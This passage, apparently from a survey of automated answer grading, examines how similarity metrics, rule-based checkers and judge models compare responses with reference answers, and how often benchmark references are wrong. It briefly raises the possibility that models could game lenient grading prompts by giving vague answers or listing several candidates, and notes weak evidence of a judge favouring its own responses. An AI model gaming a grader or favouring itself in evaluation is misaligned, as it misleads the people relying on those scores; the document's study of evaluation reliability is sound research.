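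A paragraph also makes several claims, some of which matter more than others. Another LFQA-E question is why the Yangtze estuary has so many sandbars. The reference explains that the river carries a lot of sediment, that the water slows down on the flat land and drops it, and that the tides hold the river back and increase the deposits. Without sediment there would be no sandbars, but in English translation only 6 of the reference's 59 words say that the river carries it, while 14 only give the location at the river's mouth. Word overlap therefore gives an answer more than twice as much credit for repeating the location, which was in the question, as for saying that the river carries sediment.

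A response that explains the slow water and the tides but never says where the sediment comes from is partly right, but a similarity score can't show this. A score of 0.5 could belong to a response that makes half the points in the reference's words, one that makes all of them in different words, or one that makes all of them and then rambles. BERTScore can miss omissions almost completely. When Sci2Pol deleted large sections of a machine-written brief, the brief's BERTScore against the real one hardly changed. Graders can avoid this problem by splitting the answer into separate criteria, as rubrics do.

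Responses also contain material that the reference lacks, which can lower F1 even when it is true. Suppose a response copies the catalyst reference and adds the correct sentence "It does so by providing a different pathway for the reaction". The 11 extra words reduce its F1 from 1 to 0.67. Adding the false sentence "It does so by heating up the molecules in the mixture" instead gives the same F1. Both responses score well below the one that wrongly says the catalyst raises the activation energy.

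An added falsehood can decide which answer a human expert prefers. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) asked experts to choose the better of two answers and explain why. On a question about how the body absorbs blood clots, the expert marked one answer down partly because it implied that blood thinners break up clots, which they don't.

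The reference may contain more than the answer. LFQA-E includes the question of why drinking water doesn't make the pain of a kidney stone worse. The reference begins with the causes of the pain and only later gives the answer, which is that more urine helps push the stone out. A response that gives only this answer has answered the question, but its recall is low because it omits the background.

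### The TinyV audit

Natural language can make matching fail even in mathematics, where a reference may contain only a few words of it. *TinyV* measured how often this happens. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek wrote four responses to each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems with reference answers. Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker popular in training, then compared the responses with the references.

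The team kept only responses that had a boxed answer and that Prime Verifier had rejected, about 226,000 responses to 95,000 problems. Two judge models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, regraded each one with the question and the reference in view, and the team counted a response as correct only if both accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. At least one response was wrongly rejected on 42.1% of the problems. In one source, a set of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejections were wrong.

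The judges could have accepted wrong responses, so the team checked 200 of the rescued responses by hand. All but one were correct, and that one left out part of the solution. The 38.5% figure is probably an underestimate, because it excludes correct responses that only one judge accepted.

The percentage is a share of the rejected responses, not of the correct ones, although TinyV's abstract does not clearly distinguish the two. Xin cites a false-negative rate of about 38%, which is probably this figure. As a rough calculation, four responses to each of 250,000 problems make a million, of which Prime Verifier rejected 226,000. If the other 774,000 were all correct, it rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct responses, or about 10%. The real rate would be somewhat higher, because some of the million had no boxed answer or were wrongly accepted. This is roughly in line with the recall of 0.86 to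 0.93 that Gupta and Joshi report for mathematics. So a checker that recognises about nine in ten correct answers can still be wrong in more than a third of its rejections if the model it grades is usually right.

The team then sorted the causes into seven classes with 31 subtypes. The most common class was language, where the reference or the response contained words that the other lacked or phrased differently. Formatting came next, followed by notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. Grok-3-mini assigned these classes, so the order of the causes is less certain than the total.

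The language cases are often tiny. One reference is `\text{Any odd number of participants}` and the response is "odd". Another reference is `1,3` and the response is "1 and 3". In a third case the reference lists four numbers and the response attaches a variable name to each. (The team went on to train a small model to recheck rejections like these.)

The audit covers only boxed answers in mathematics, so we can't infer the error rate for paragraphs from it. It does show that even a phrase can make a checker designed for formulas fail.

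### Comparisons with human judgement

The similarity measures were at least designed for prose, and several studies have compared them with people's judgements of long answers. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) found ROUGE-L useless for telling valid long answers from invalid ones. Trivial baselines scored almost as well as strong answers, and even the strong answers scored low. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and many, such as what causes traffic, have several good answers.

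Xu and colleagues took questions from the same forum and from a history forum, and hired experts in seven fields, including biology, physics and chemistry, to choose between pairs of answers. They then checked how often each measure gave the higher score to the answer the expert chose. ROUGE did so for 58% of pairs, BERTScore for 57%, and BLEURT, another measure built on a language model, for 62%. Two experts agreed with each other on 80%. Choosing the longer answer matched the expert 68% of the time, more often than any of the three measures, although length did much worse on some of the other data in the study. The results for the three measures come from only 109 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about nine points, so ROUGE and BERTScore may have done no better than chance.

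LFQA-E is much larger, with 7,323 pairs of responses to 1,618 questions on 15 topics. The English questions come from the same Reddit forum and the Chinese ones from school and university exams. Fan and colleagues had experts check that every reference contains all the information needed to answer its question, whereas each reference in the earlier data was just another forum answer. Annotators picked out the needed information in each reference, looked for it in both responses, and chose the better response or declared a tie.

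| Method | Agreement with annotators | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the longer response | 47.7% | 49.8% |
| ROUGE-1 | 52.6% | 55.7% |
| BERTScore | 53.3% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 62.5% | not reported |
| People with doctorates | 79.9% | not reported |

The last column is easier to interpret because it excludes ties, so random guessing would be right half the time. ROUGE and BERTScore do about six points better than that. Fan and colleagues explain that two long responses on the same topic share many words with the reference regardless of their quality, and that the other words obscure the important ones.

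However, these pairs were hard by design. The human responses in each pair had similar exam marks or numbers of upvotes, and the machine responses came from two models of similar ability. The measures would presumably do better on pairs with a larger difference in quality. The test also involved picking the better of two responses, whereas a verifier has to decide whether a single response is good enough.

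In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five small models answer 11,528 Reddit questions and compared each answer with people's replies to the same question and to a different, randomly chosen one. These are opinion questions with no correct answers, so the study doesn't directly test correctness, but it does show what the scores respond to. The cosine similarity of whole-text embeddings separated matched pairs from random pairs by about two standard deviations, but it gave all five models nearly the same score.

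The five models' BERTScores, between 85.3% and 86.6%, are weak evidence of agreement with the human replies, because answers to the wrong question scored only one to three points lower. The precision component of BERTScore seemed to separate the models, but most of the difference disappeared when Krishnappa and colleagues adjusted for answer length.

These results suggest that embedding similarity mostly detects whether a response is on topic. That is useful in a search engine but less so in grading a science test, where almost every response is on topic, including the wrong ones.

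Matching agrees better with human ratings on closed factual questions than on open-ended ones. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) had people rate 2,079 answers from seven models for correctness and informativeness. They then calculated the correlation between the human ranking of the answers and each automatic measure's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. On factual questions from Wikipedia pages, the correlation averaged 0.57 across the seven models for ROUGE-L and 0.56 for BERTScore. On open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, the averages were 0.06 and 0.02. Both measures also tended to give longer answers lower scores.

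On a third set, which contains ambiguous factual questions, ROUGE-L and BERTScore averaged only 0.18 and 0.20, but exact match reached 0.43. Exact match here is a cruder test that looks for a few short known answers anywhere in the response and ignores the rest, while the other two metrics compare the whole text.

*CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, has the most favourable results for word overlap. When used to compare systems by the average quality of their answers, ROUGE-L and similar measures had correlations above 0.85 with human judgements of correctness. They were less reliable on individual answers. This would make sense if the errors are large but affect every system about equally, so that they cancel out over many questions. BERTScore did worse than simple word overlap here, contrary to the common view, repeated in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, that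 it tracks human judgement better than ROUGE.

ROUGE might be adequate for a benchmark that only ranks systems, provided the systems write in similar styles. Training can't rely on averaging across responses in the same way, because each response is rewarded according to its own verdict.

### What better text processing could fix

More clean-up rules of the kind that rule-based checkers already use, such as one that turns "1 and 3" into `1,3`, would fix many of the short failures. A program can also reduce words to their stems, so that "increases" matches "increased". These fixes would correct a good part of the errors TinyV found, including most of the formatting and notation errors and some of the language ones.

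Someone who understands the question can prevent other failures by preparing the reference beforehand. A chemist could list "energy barrier" as a synonym for "activation energy", and a doctor could cut the kidney stone reference down to the sentence that answers the question. The check can then be mechanical, like the exact match that did well in Xian and colleagues' study, but the preparation only covers wordings that somebody thought of.

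The remaining failures depend on what the response means. Accepting the catalyst paraphrase requires knowing that more successful collisions make a reaction faster. Rejecting the claim about heating the molecules requires some chemistry, because the reference doesn't mention heat. Rules for negation and for opposites such as "raises" and "lowers" would catch the simplest reversals, but "lowers the activation energy" and "raises the fraction of collisions that succeed" agree even though their verbs are opposites.

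A grader who understands both texts still can't always judge the response, because the reference may not say which points a response needs, as with the archosaur answer. Xu and colleagues' experts disagreed on about one pair of answers in five, often because one cared more about completeness and another about accuracy or ease of reading.

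## What if the reference answer is wrong or incomplete?

Even a verifier that understood both texts perfectly would measure only whether the response agrees with the reference, which may itself be wrong. Like broken LaTeX in a reference, a wrong reference makes the verifier reject correct responses, but it can also reward mistakes. Suppose a share w of a benchmark's references is wrong, and a model has true accuracy p and gives the same wrong answer as a wrong reference with probability m. A perfect comparison then produces

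measured score = p(1 − w) + w·m

With p = 0.60, w = 0.18 and m = 0.05, the score is 0.50.

A model is more likely to repeat a reference answer's mistake if both rely on the same misleading source. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, asks how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine stays usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The reference answer is one hour. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, read the US pharmacy standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials, and that pharmacists should use an ampoule immediately. It traced the confusion to a slide on a Californian government website, and that slide often leads AI research tools to the same wrong answer.

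Other references were right when written but have since become outdated. Saturn had 83 known moons at the start of 2023, but astronomers announced dozens more that year. A reference can also give only one of several acceptable answers, as with the GPQA question for which the stored answer is 10⁻⁴ electronvolts but 10⁻³ is also correct.

Sometimes the question is too vague to have one answer. Humanity's Last Exam asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the reference answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of oganesson, that it is probably a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A chemist who excluded oganesson would answer radon.

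### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse reported that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the reference answers to 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The check combined human review and AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

FutureHouse blamed the way the benchmark's developers chose questions. Writers had to submit questions that leading models got wrong, and reviewers didn't have to verify a solution in full if this would take more than five minutes. Keeping only the questions that models get wrong raises the share with wrong reference answers, because models' answers almost never match a wrong reference. If 5 in 100 submitted questions have wrong references and models solve 80% of the other 95, the filter keeps 19 sound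 questions and all 5 faulty ones, so 21% of the finished benchmark is faulty.

The benchmark's developers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI replied in a revised version of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which reports two audits of 300 questions each. Experts disagreed with the reference answer on 15.4% of questions in one audit and about 18% in the other, which covered biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule the developers consider close to FutureHouse's. They say this much disagreement is normal for expert-level material.

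With 300 questions, the 18% has a margin of error of about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 18% and 29%. The two groups also counted different things, since FutureHouse looked for contrary evidence in the literature, while Phan and colleagues asked whether experts agreed with the answer.

FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions, and Phan and colleagues planned a version they would keep updating. The most extensive correction so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026), which examined all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the reference answer and the worked solution separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the reference. Internal reviewers then accepted 668 questions unchanged, requiring positive evidence that both the question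 and its answer were sound.

For faulty questions that looked repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections that kept each question's original purpose, and reviewers chose or combined these to produce 1,143 revised questions. The reviewers couldn't settle the other 689, which were published with notes on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it.

In many revised questions, only the worked solution was wrong, which doesn't affect scores, so these numbers don't show that most of the references were wrong. The change in scores gives a better idea of how many corrections mattered. Among the text-only questions, GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on those whose wording or answer had changed and 9.95 points overall. If the changed questions account for the whole gain, they make up 26% (9.95/38.04) of the text-only questions. The same calculation for the other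 six models gives between 24% and 29%.

Most mistakes in the reference answers were plain errors rather than problems of format or completeness. In one case, the reference attributed a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, to damage in the reticular formation. The reviewers changed the location to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

Other corrections are debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. One question is what acceptance rate to expect when the two models are identical. The old reference answer was less than 1, because graphics chips carry out the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer who ran the test might well measure slightly less, so the old answer could be better if the question is meant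 as a practical one.

The repaired questions are also surprisingly easy. Grok 4.1 got 43% of them right, while its overall score implies that it got only about 24% of the rest right. The original filter can explain part of this gap, because an easy question could pass it if the reference was wrong. But the repair process also used models' answers as evidence, so some of the new references may have moved towards the answers models tend to give, even when those are wrong.

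### Errors in other benchmarks

Careful vetting doesn't prevent errors either. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems in FrontierMath, which typically take a researcher hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. These figures include errors in the questions as well as in the answers.

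GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, appears to be cleaner. The benchmark catalogue LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of its questions may be invalid, and lists the best models at 93–94% in June 2026. A model that answered every valid question correctly and guessed among the four options on the rest would score about 94%. If the estimate is right, higher scores might only show that a model has learned to match the errors.

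### When a judge disagrees with the reference

Rule-based checkers can't detect a wrong reference, but judge models often have enough knowledge to contradict one. Phan and colleagues instruct their judge not to argue for any answer other than the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 judge models stick to a reference that contradicts what they learned in training.

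They took questions with short factual answers from four datasets, including SciQ, which covers school science, and replaced each reference answer with a wrong one. Some replacements were unrelated answers of the same type, such as the name of someone who never played football for a question about a goalkeeper. Others were plausible mistakes, such as a different goalkeeper. For each question, they prepared one response that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. The judges graded both responses against both references, and a verdict counted as correct if it followed the reference the judge was given.

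The table shows the percentage of right verdicts on SciQ, first with the original references and then with the replacements.

| Judge model | Unrelated replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 → 35.1 | 84.7 → 69.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
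| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

A judge that rejected every response would score 50%, and one that ignored the replacement reference and graded only from its own knowledge would score 0. Accuracy fell most on responses that matched the wrong reference, which the judges often rejected despite the match. Rejections alone can't explain Qwen-2.5-72B's score of 35.1%, so it must also have accepted at least 30% of the true answers that contradicted the reference.

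Lee, Hwang and colleagues found good evidence that the judges' own stored knowledge caused the loss. The loss almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given. It was also smaller on facts that change quickly, where a model's stored knowledge is less reliable. SciQ, whose facts are stable and well known, produced the largest losses for most judges.

Changing the prompt helped only partly. With unrelated replacements on SciQ, telling GPT-4o more directly to follow the reference cut its loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2. With plausible replacements, step-by-step reasoning cut the loss from 22.0 points to 17.8.

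The paper calls this a fundamental limitation of judge models, but that seems too strong, given that GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four datasets in its own tests. Real errors in references are probably more like the plausible replacements than the unrelated ones. The tests also used short answers inside single sentences, so they don't show how a judge handles one false claim in a long reference.

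### Should the judge obey?

GPT-5's high score here means that it accepted nearly every false answer that matched a false reference and rejected nearly every true answer. On a benchmark with many wrong references, a judge that always follows the reference carries all of their errors into its grades.

When a judge overrules the reference, the check is no longer reference-based, and the score depends on the judge's own answer. Overruling improves the verdicts only if the judge is more reliable than the references. Suppose 90% of the references are right, the judge would answer half of the questions correctly, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the reference is right 82% of the time, the judge is right 9% of the time, and both are wrong the rest of the time. If the judge could answer 97% of the questions correctly, it would be right in about three-quarters of the disagreements.

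Letting the judge overrule the reference makes most sense on easy questions, where a reference is least necessary. On a benchmark that is hard for the best models, the questions will usually be hard for the judge too. The judge may also make the same errors as the model it is grading, particularly if the two had similar training, and would then accept mistakes that the reference could have caught.

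A developer can avoid part of the problem by asking the judge for two outputs, a verdict on whether the response matches the reference and a warning if the reference looks wrong. The score uses only the verdict, and someone investigates the warnings.

### Repairing the references

Rechecking every reference answer is the most thorough remedy, but it takes a lot of expert time, so developers can focus on the most suspicious questions. Stanford AI Lab describes statistical methods for finding invalid questions from the pattern of many models' right and wrong answers. A question that strong models fail and weak models pass would be an obvious candidate. These methods found more invalid questions than simpler rules did, but each method soon stopped finding new ones, and different methods caught different errors.

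Low model confidence can also be a sign that a question is faulty. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question texts, average confidence on those questions rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model.

However, signals from models can miss a wrong reference, such as the one for the ampoule question, if most models make the same mistake. A review that examines only the questions models fail will therefore tend to raise scores, because it corrects references that unfairly lowered them but misses those that gave models undeserved points.

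Listing several accepted answers works when there are only a few, such as the old and new names of a species. The GPQA question about energies has too many correct answers to list, so its reference needs to state a condition instead. For an outdated reference, adding a date to the question is often enough, since the number of moons known in January 2023 won't change.

Ill-posed questions are hard to remove because people often disagree about which ones they are. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, asked roughly 100 students for science questions with natural errors in them. Two trained annotators then judged whether each question that passed an initial screening was meaningful in style but impossible to answer as written. Of about 18,000 questions, both annotators said yes to 2,610 and only one said yes to 13,198 (73%).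 Some of this disagreement may have been about whether a fault was too trivial to include.

In one of their examples, the task is to compute a classifier's F1 given an accuracy of 95%, a precision of 90% and a recall of 85% on balanced data. The formula gives 0.874, but the three figures can't all be true, since that precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 88%. If 0.874 were the stored reference, a verifier would reject a response that pointed out the inconsistency.

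Models can help find faulty questions when asked to look for them. On 1,000 faulty questions, GPT-4 identified the problem in 34.9% when only told to answer, and in 88.1% when asked whether the question had an issue. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 10.8% and 95.0%. But every question in this test was faulty, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't show how many sound questions a model would wrongly reject if used as a filter.

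Sending conflicts to experts is practical for a benchmark. If a quarter of 2,500 questions are flagged, experts have 625 to examine, and every later test benefits from their work. It is much harder for a training set like Dr. SCI, where flagging just 5% of a million questions would give experts 50,000 to examine. Dropping the flagged questions is more realistic there, although it also removes some that are sound but difficult.

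Expert agreement doesn't prove that a question is sound, either. An NYU post about GPQA raises the possibility that a question's writer and the expert who validated it understood it differently. The only way the post offers to find out is for the two to talk through each question.

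## How well do general language models judge equivalence?

A judge model can recognise that "energy barrier" means "activation energy" even if nobody has listed them as synonyms. A developer prompts a general model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini, with the question, the reference answer and the response (or just its final answer), and asks whether the two answers agree. The judge usually writes a short analysis and then a verdict in a fixed form, such as TRUE or FALSE, which a program can read.

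Grading an answer is much easier with a reference than without one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives an example from MMLU-Pro. The question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 g of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The reference is 0 J/K, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, calculated only the gas's gain and answered 2.89 J/K. A judge with the reference only needs to see that 2.89 isn't 0. Without it, the judge has to notice the word "total" and know that it includes the surroundings, even though 2.89 J/K is what the textbook formula gives for the gas.

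### What a grading prompt settles

The StudyBench prompt, which Chen and colleagues print in full, is among the more detailed. The judge receives the problem, the official solution and final answer, the model's whole solution, and the answer extracted from it. It must grade only the final answer, regardless of how good the reasoning is. It must treat 20 kT and 2 × 10⁴ T as the same magnetic field, and accept formulas that use either the symbol c or the numerical speed of light.

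Other developers answer the same questions differently. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes AnswerAutoGrader, which is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a grading prompt for olympiad mathematics. The table compares its rules with those of StudyBench and the answer-matching study.

| | StudyBench | AnswerAutoGrader | Answer matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Equivalent units count as equal | No rule | No rule |
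| Rounding | Accept if both numbers round to the same value at the reference's precision | Exactly the same value, however written | Less than 1% apart |
| Several-part answers | Every part must match, normally in order | Every part must match; order matters only in ordered lists | Must cover everything in the reference |
| Extra claims | Accept a phrase inside a longer explanation if it clearly names the right concept | Reject if there is no single clear answer | Accept extra detail and additional correct answers |

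The choice among these rules can change a verdict. If the reference is 9.4 yards and the response is 9.361, the StudyBench and answer-matching rules accept it, but the AnswerAutoGrader rules, read literally, reject it. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reproduces a prompt for science olympiad questions that allows rounding to one decimal place, with 6.69 and 6.7 as its example. It's unclear how a judge should apply that rule when the reference is 3 × 10⁻⁷.

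The rule on extra claims matters most for long answers. Under the answer-matching prompt, the judge should accept "Labrador" when the reference is "dog", and should allow additional answers if they are correct. But the judge is also instructed not to assess whether the response is correct, so it has no clear way to handle a false extra claim. A response that covered the whole reference and added a falsehood could pass. The study did not test whether models could exploit this by giving vague answers or listing several candidates.

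Some prompts give the reference much less weight. *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (2026) tells its judges to rely mainly on their own knowledge of telecommunications and to use the reference "only as a semantic guide", so the verdicts depend on how much the judges know about 5G.

### Agreement on short answers

The answer-matching study turned multiple-choice questions into open ones by removing the options and keeping the correct option as the reference. Two of its researchers then graded four models' responses by hand, using web search and calculators, covering 800 responses to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without its options and whether it had only one correct answer. The comparison with automatic graders uses only the 493 MMLU-Pro questions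 and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that met both criteria.

The study also used the hardest problems in MATH, where a rule-based checker supplied the true verdicts. The table shows how well other methods agreed with the checker, measured by Scott's π. This is a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that estimates chance agreement from the two graders' average acceptance rate.

| Method | Scott's π on MATH |
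|---|---|
| Judge model with the reference | 0.97–0.98 |
| Judge model without the reference | 0.72 |
| Tested model marks each option true or false | 0.43 |
| Tested model picks an option (multiple choice) | 0.26 |

Multiple choice does badly here because a model can often pick the right option for a problem that it can't solve on its own. When the model marked each option true or false, its average score was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which problems it had solved.

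The methods ranked in a similar order on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, where humans graded the answers. Larger judges such as DeepSeek V3, when given the reference answer, agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, came close. Judges did worse without the reference, and multiple choice did worse still. When DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without the reference, more than 80% of their errors were false positives.

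These results are for very short answers. The references are former multiple-choice options, so most are a number, a term or a phrase. Even one of the longer options in MMLU-Pro, a list of six parts of a cell, is only 12 words. The filtering also removed more than a third of the hand-graded questions, including those with several correct answers, where comparison with a single reference is least reliable. The human graders followed nearly the same rules as those in the judge's prompt, such as the 1% tolerance. The study therefore shows that a judge can apply an agreed matching rule, but not whether the rule is a good one.

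AnswerAutoGrader did just as well on mathematics. Human experts graded 800 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 and found 525 correct. AnswerAutoGrader wrongly rejected 8 of the 525 and wrongly accepted 1 of the other 275, so it agreed with the experts on 98.9% of the solutions, with a kappa of about 0.98. It can recognize equivalent answers that most rule-based checkers would miss because the wording differs, such as "all real numbers except −4" for (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞). This fits the earlier result that o3 was right in 94% of its disagreements with Math-Verify.

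However, Luong and colleagues had rewritten many of the problems to make the answers easy to check. One problem originally asked which whole numbers satisfy a condition, and the answer was "All powers of 2 and all odd numbers". The new version asks how many such numbers there are from 2 to 2,000, and the answer is 1,009. So the 98.9% is partly a result of well-designed questions. A benchmark developer can do the same when a question has a natural numerical version, but it's hard to see how to do it for a question about why something happens.

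Newer models also agree well with people on short answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three graduate annotators checked the verdicts of GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, on four models' responses, using a three-way scale instead of right or wrong. Agreement was between 90% and 93%, with a kappa between 0.82 and 0.88. The judge ranked the four models in the same order as the annotators did, but scored all of them slightly higher. The gap was largest for its own responses, at 2.0 points, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for the other three models, but that difference is too small to be strong evidence of favouritism.

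### Mathematical proofs

Luong and colleagues also tried to grade whole proofs, which have no final answer to compare. Their ProofAutoGrader gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference proof and marking guidelines for each problem. Across 14 models, its average marks correlated with experts' marks at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones.

It was less reliable on individual proofs. It accepted one that wrongly inferred B ≥ C from A ≥ B and A ≥ C. It also failed a novel solution because one lemma was false as stated, although the lemma was easy to repair and a human grader had given the solution 6 out of 7. Luong and colleagues therefore used human marks for all their main results on proofs, but relied on AnswerAutoGrader for the short answers.

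Judges did much worse without a reference proof or guidelines. On 1,000 proofs that experts had sorted into four grades of roughly equal size, the best judge, o3, chose the right grade 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

### From one-mark questions to essays

A Durham University study better tests whether success on short answers carries over to long ones, because it used the same models to judge several kinds of physics work. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared human marks with those of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. It also averaged the five models' marks to form a committee.

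The shortest answers were responses to 1,151 school and textbook questions, mostly worth one or two marks. Another 771 questions came from Durham's own exams and were mostly worth three to six marks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written all of these responses in an earlier study, so real students' mistakes may differ. The longest answers were essays of about 300 words on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics, grouped into 55 scripts of five essays each.

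The judges marked every response to the school and textbook questions three times, once without a solution, once with the official solution, and once with a false solution containing an error such as a flipped sign or a number ten times too large. They marked the essays first without guidance, then with the guidance that the human markers had used, and finally with that guidance and five scripts that people had already marked.

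The table shows the committee's results. The error is the average difference from the human mark, as a share of the marks available. Rank agreement is the correlation between the committee's ranking of the responses and the human ranking.

| Task | What the judges had | Error | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and textbook questions | No solution | 0.127 | 0.85 |
| School and textbook questions | Official solution | 0.083 | 0.89 |
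| School and textbook questions | False solution | 0.316 | 0.77 |
| University exam questions | No solution | 0.216 | 0.70 |
| Essays | No guidance | 0.134 | 0.09 |
| Essays | Guidance | 0.129 | −0.04 |
| Essays | Guidance and marked examples | 0.032 | 0.03 |

Giving the judges the official solution cut their error by about a third, but the error was still larger than the 0.051 by which individual human markers differed from their majority verdict. The solution mainly helped them catch wrong answers. Without it, all five judges gave full marks to 13 responses that people had given zero, compared with only two when they had it. One of the 13 calculated the force on the bottom of a swimming pool but left out atmospheric pressure.

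The solution did not help the judges recognise correct answers that looked different from it. With it, the number of responses that people gave full marks and all five judges gave zero rose from 9 to 12. The study's examples of these errors include an answer of 9.361 yards where the textbook has 9.4, and an estimate of how many books fit in a library. The study's prompt had no rule for rounding or estimates, so a more detailed prompt might have prevented some of them.

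A tolerance would not fix everything, though. In one of the two remaining cases of undeserved full marks, the response used the wrong physics to calculate the force on a cork and got about 5,882 newtons. The reference is 5,760, only 2% less, so a judge that compares only final answers could reasonably accept the response. The other question asked how to compare a hot water bottle and a heated seed pack fairly. The official solution gives a sample answer but no standard for how precise a response has to be, and the judges accepted a vague response that people had rejected. Many longer reference answers, including the one about archosaurs, also lack such a standard.

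The judges deferred only partly to the false solutions, although Yeadon and colleagues conclude that they followed the reference instead of checking the physics. On responses that people had given full marks, the judges' average error with a false solution was between about 0.29 and 0.60, depending on the model, so these responses still received between about 40% and 71% of the marks. A judge that followed the false solution completely would have given most of them little or nothing. This fits the earlier evidence that judges sometimes override a reference they can identify as wrong.

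### Where the evidence runs out

The judges agreed less closely with human markers on the university exam questions than on the shorter questions. Within each set, the error also tended to grow with the number of marks available. Some of the difference between the sets may come from the human marks, since one person marked each exam response and three people marked each response to the shorter questions. But multi-step answers do seem harder to judge.

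On the essays, the judges' rank agreement with the human markers was near zero, but the human markers' average rank agreement with each other was only 0.05, so there was no reliable order for the judges to match. The essays were also similar in quality, with most human marks in the 60s. Giving the judges marked examples cut their error to a quarter of its earlier size, but rank agreement stayed near zero. The examples taught the judges which marks were usual, and a marker that gave every essay the same typical mark would also have a small error.

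So the study can't show whether the judges are bad at marking essays, though it does show that a low average error is weak evidence of good marking. In addition, the essay guidance listed course content and possible ideas rather than giving a reference answer.

Length probably matters less than whether the task defines a good response. The study also included 1,400 scientific plots, which have no single correct version but have visible features such as labelled axes and sensible scales. The three judges that could read images marked the plots without a reference plot, and their rank agreements with the human markers were between 0.84 and 0.91.

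The ideal test for long scientific answers would use paragraph-long explanations, references of similar length, and human graders who agree with each other. LFQA-E comes closest, and on it GPT-5 agreed with the annotators much less often than people with doctorates did. Although its answer pairs were deliberately hard, near-perfect agreement on short answers doesn't justify expecting the same on paragraphs.

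Partial credit adds to the uncertainty. AnswerAutoGrader forbids it, which is sensible when the answer is a single number. But if a reference gives three causes and a response gives two, the judge has to grade the response as either right or wrong, and under the answer-matching rule it is wrong. Asking the judge for a mark instead allows partial credit, but the judge then has to decide how much each cause is worth unless the developer specifies it.

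### Changes to the prompt

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change a judge's verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two differently worded versions of the same instruction. Even after accounting for judges contradicting themselves on identical prompts, the study found that rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and meaningfully on two. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), changing the prompt template reversed the judge's usual preference between two responses in 5 of 20 cases. That sample is small, and choosing between two responses leaves more room for taste than checking one against a reference.

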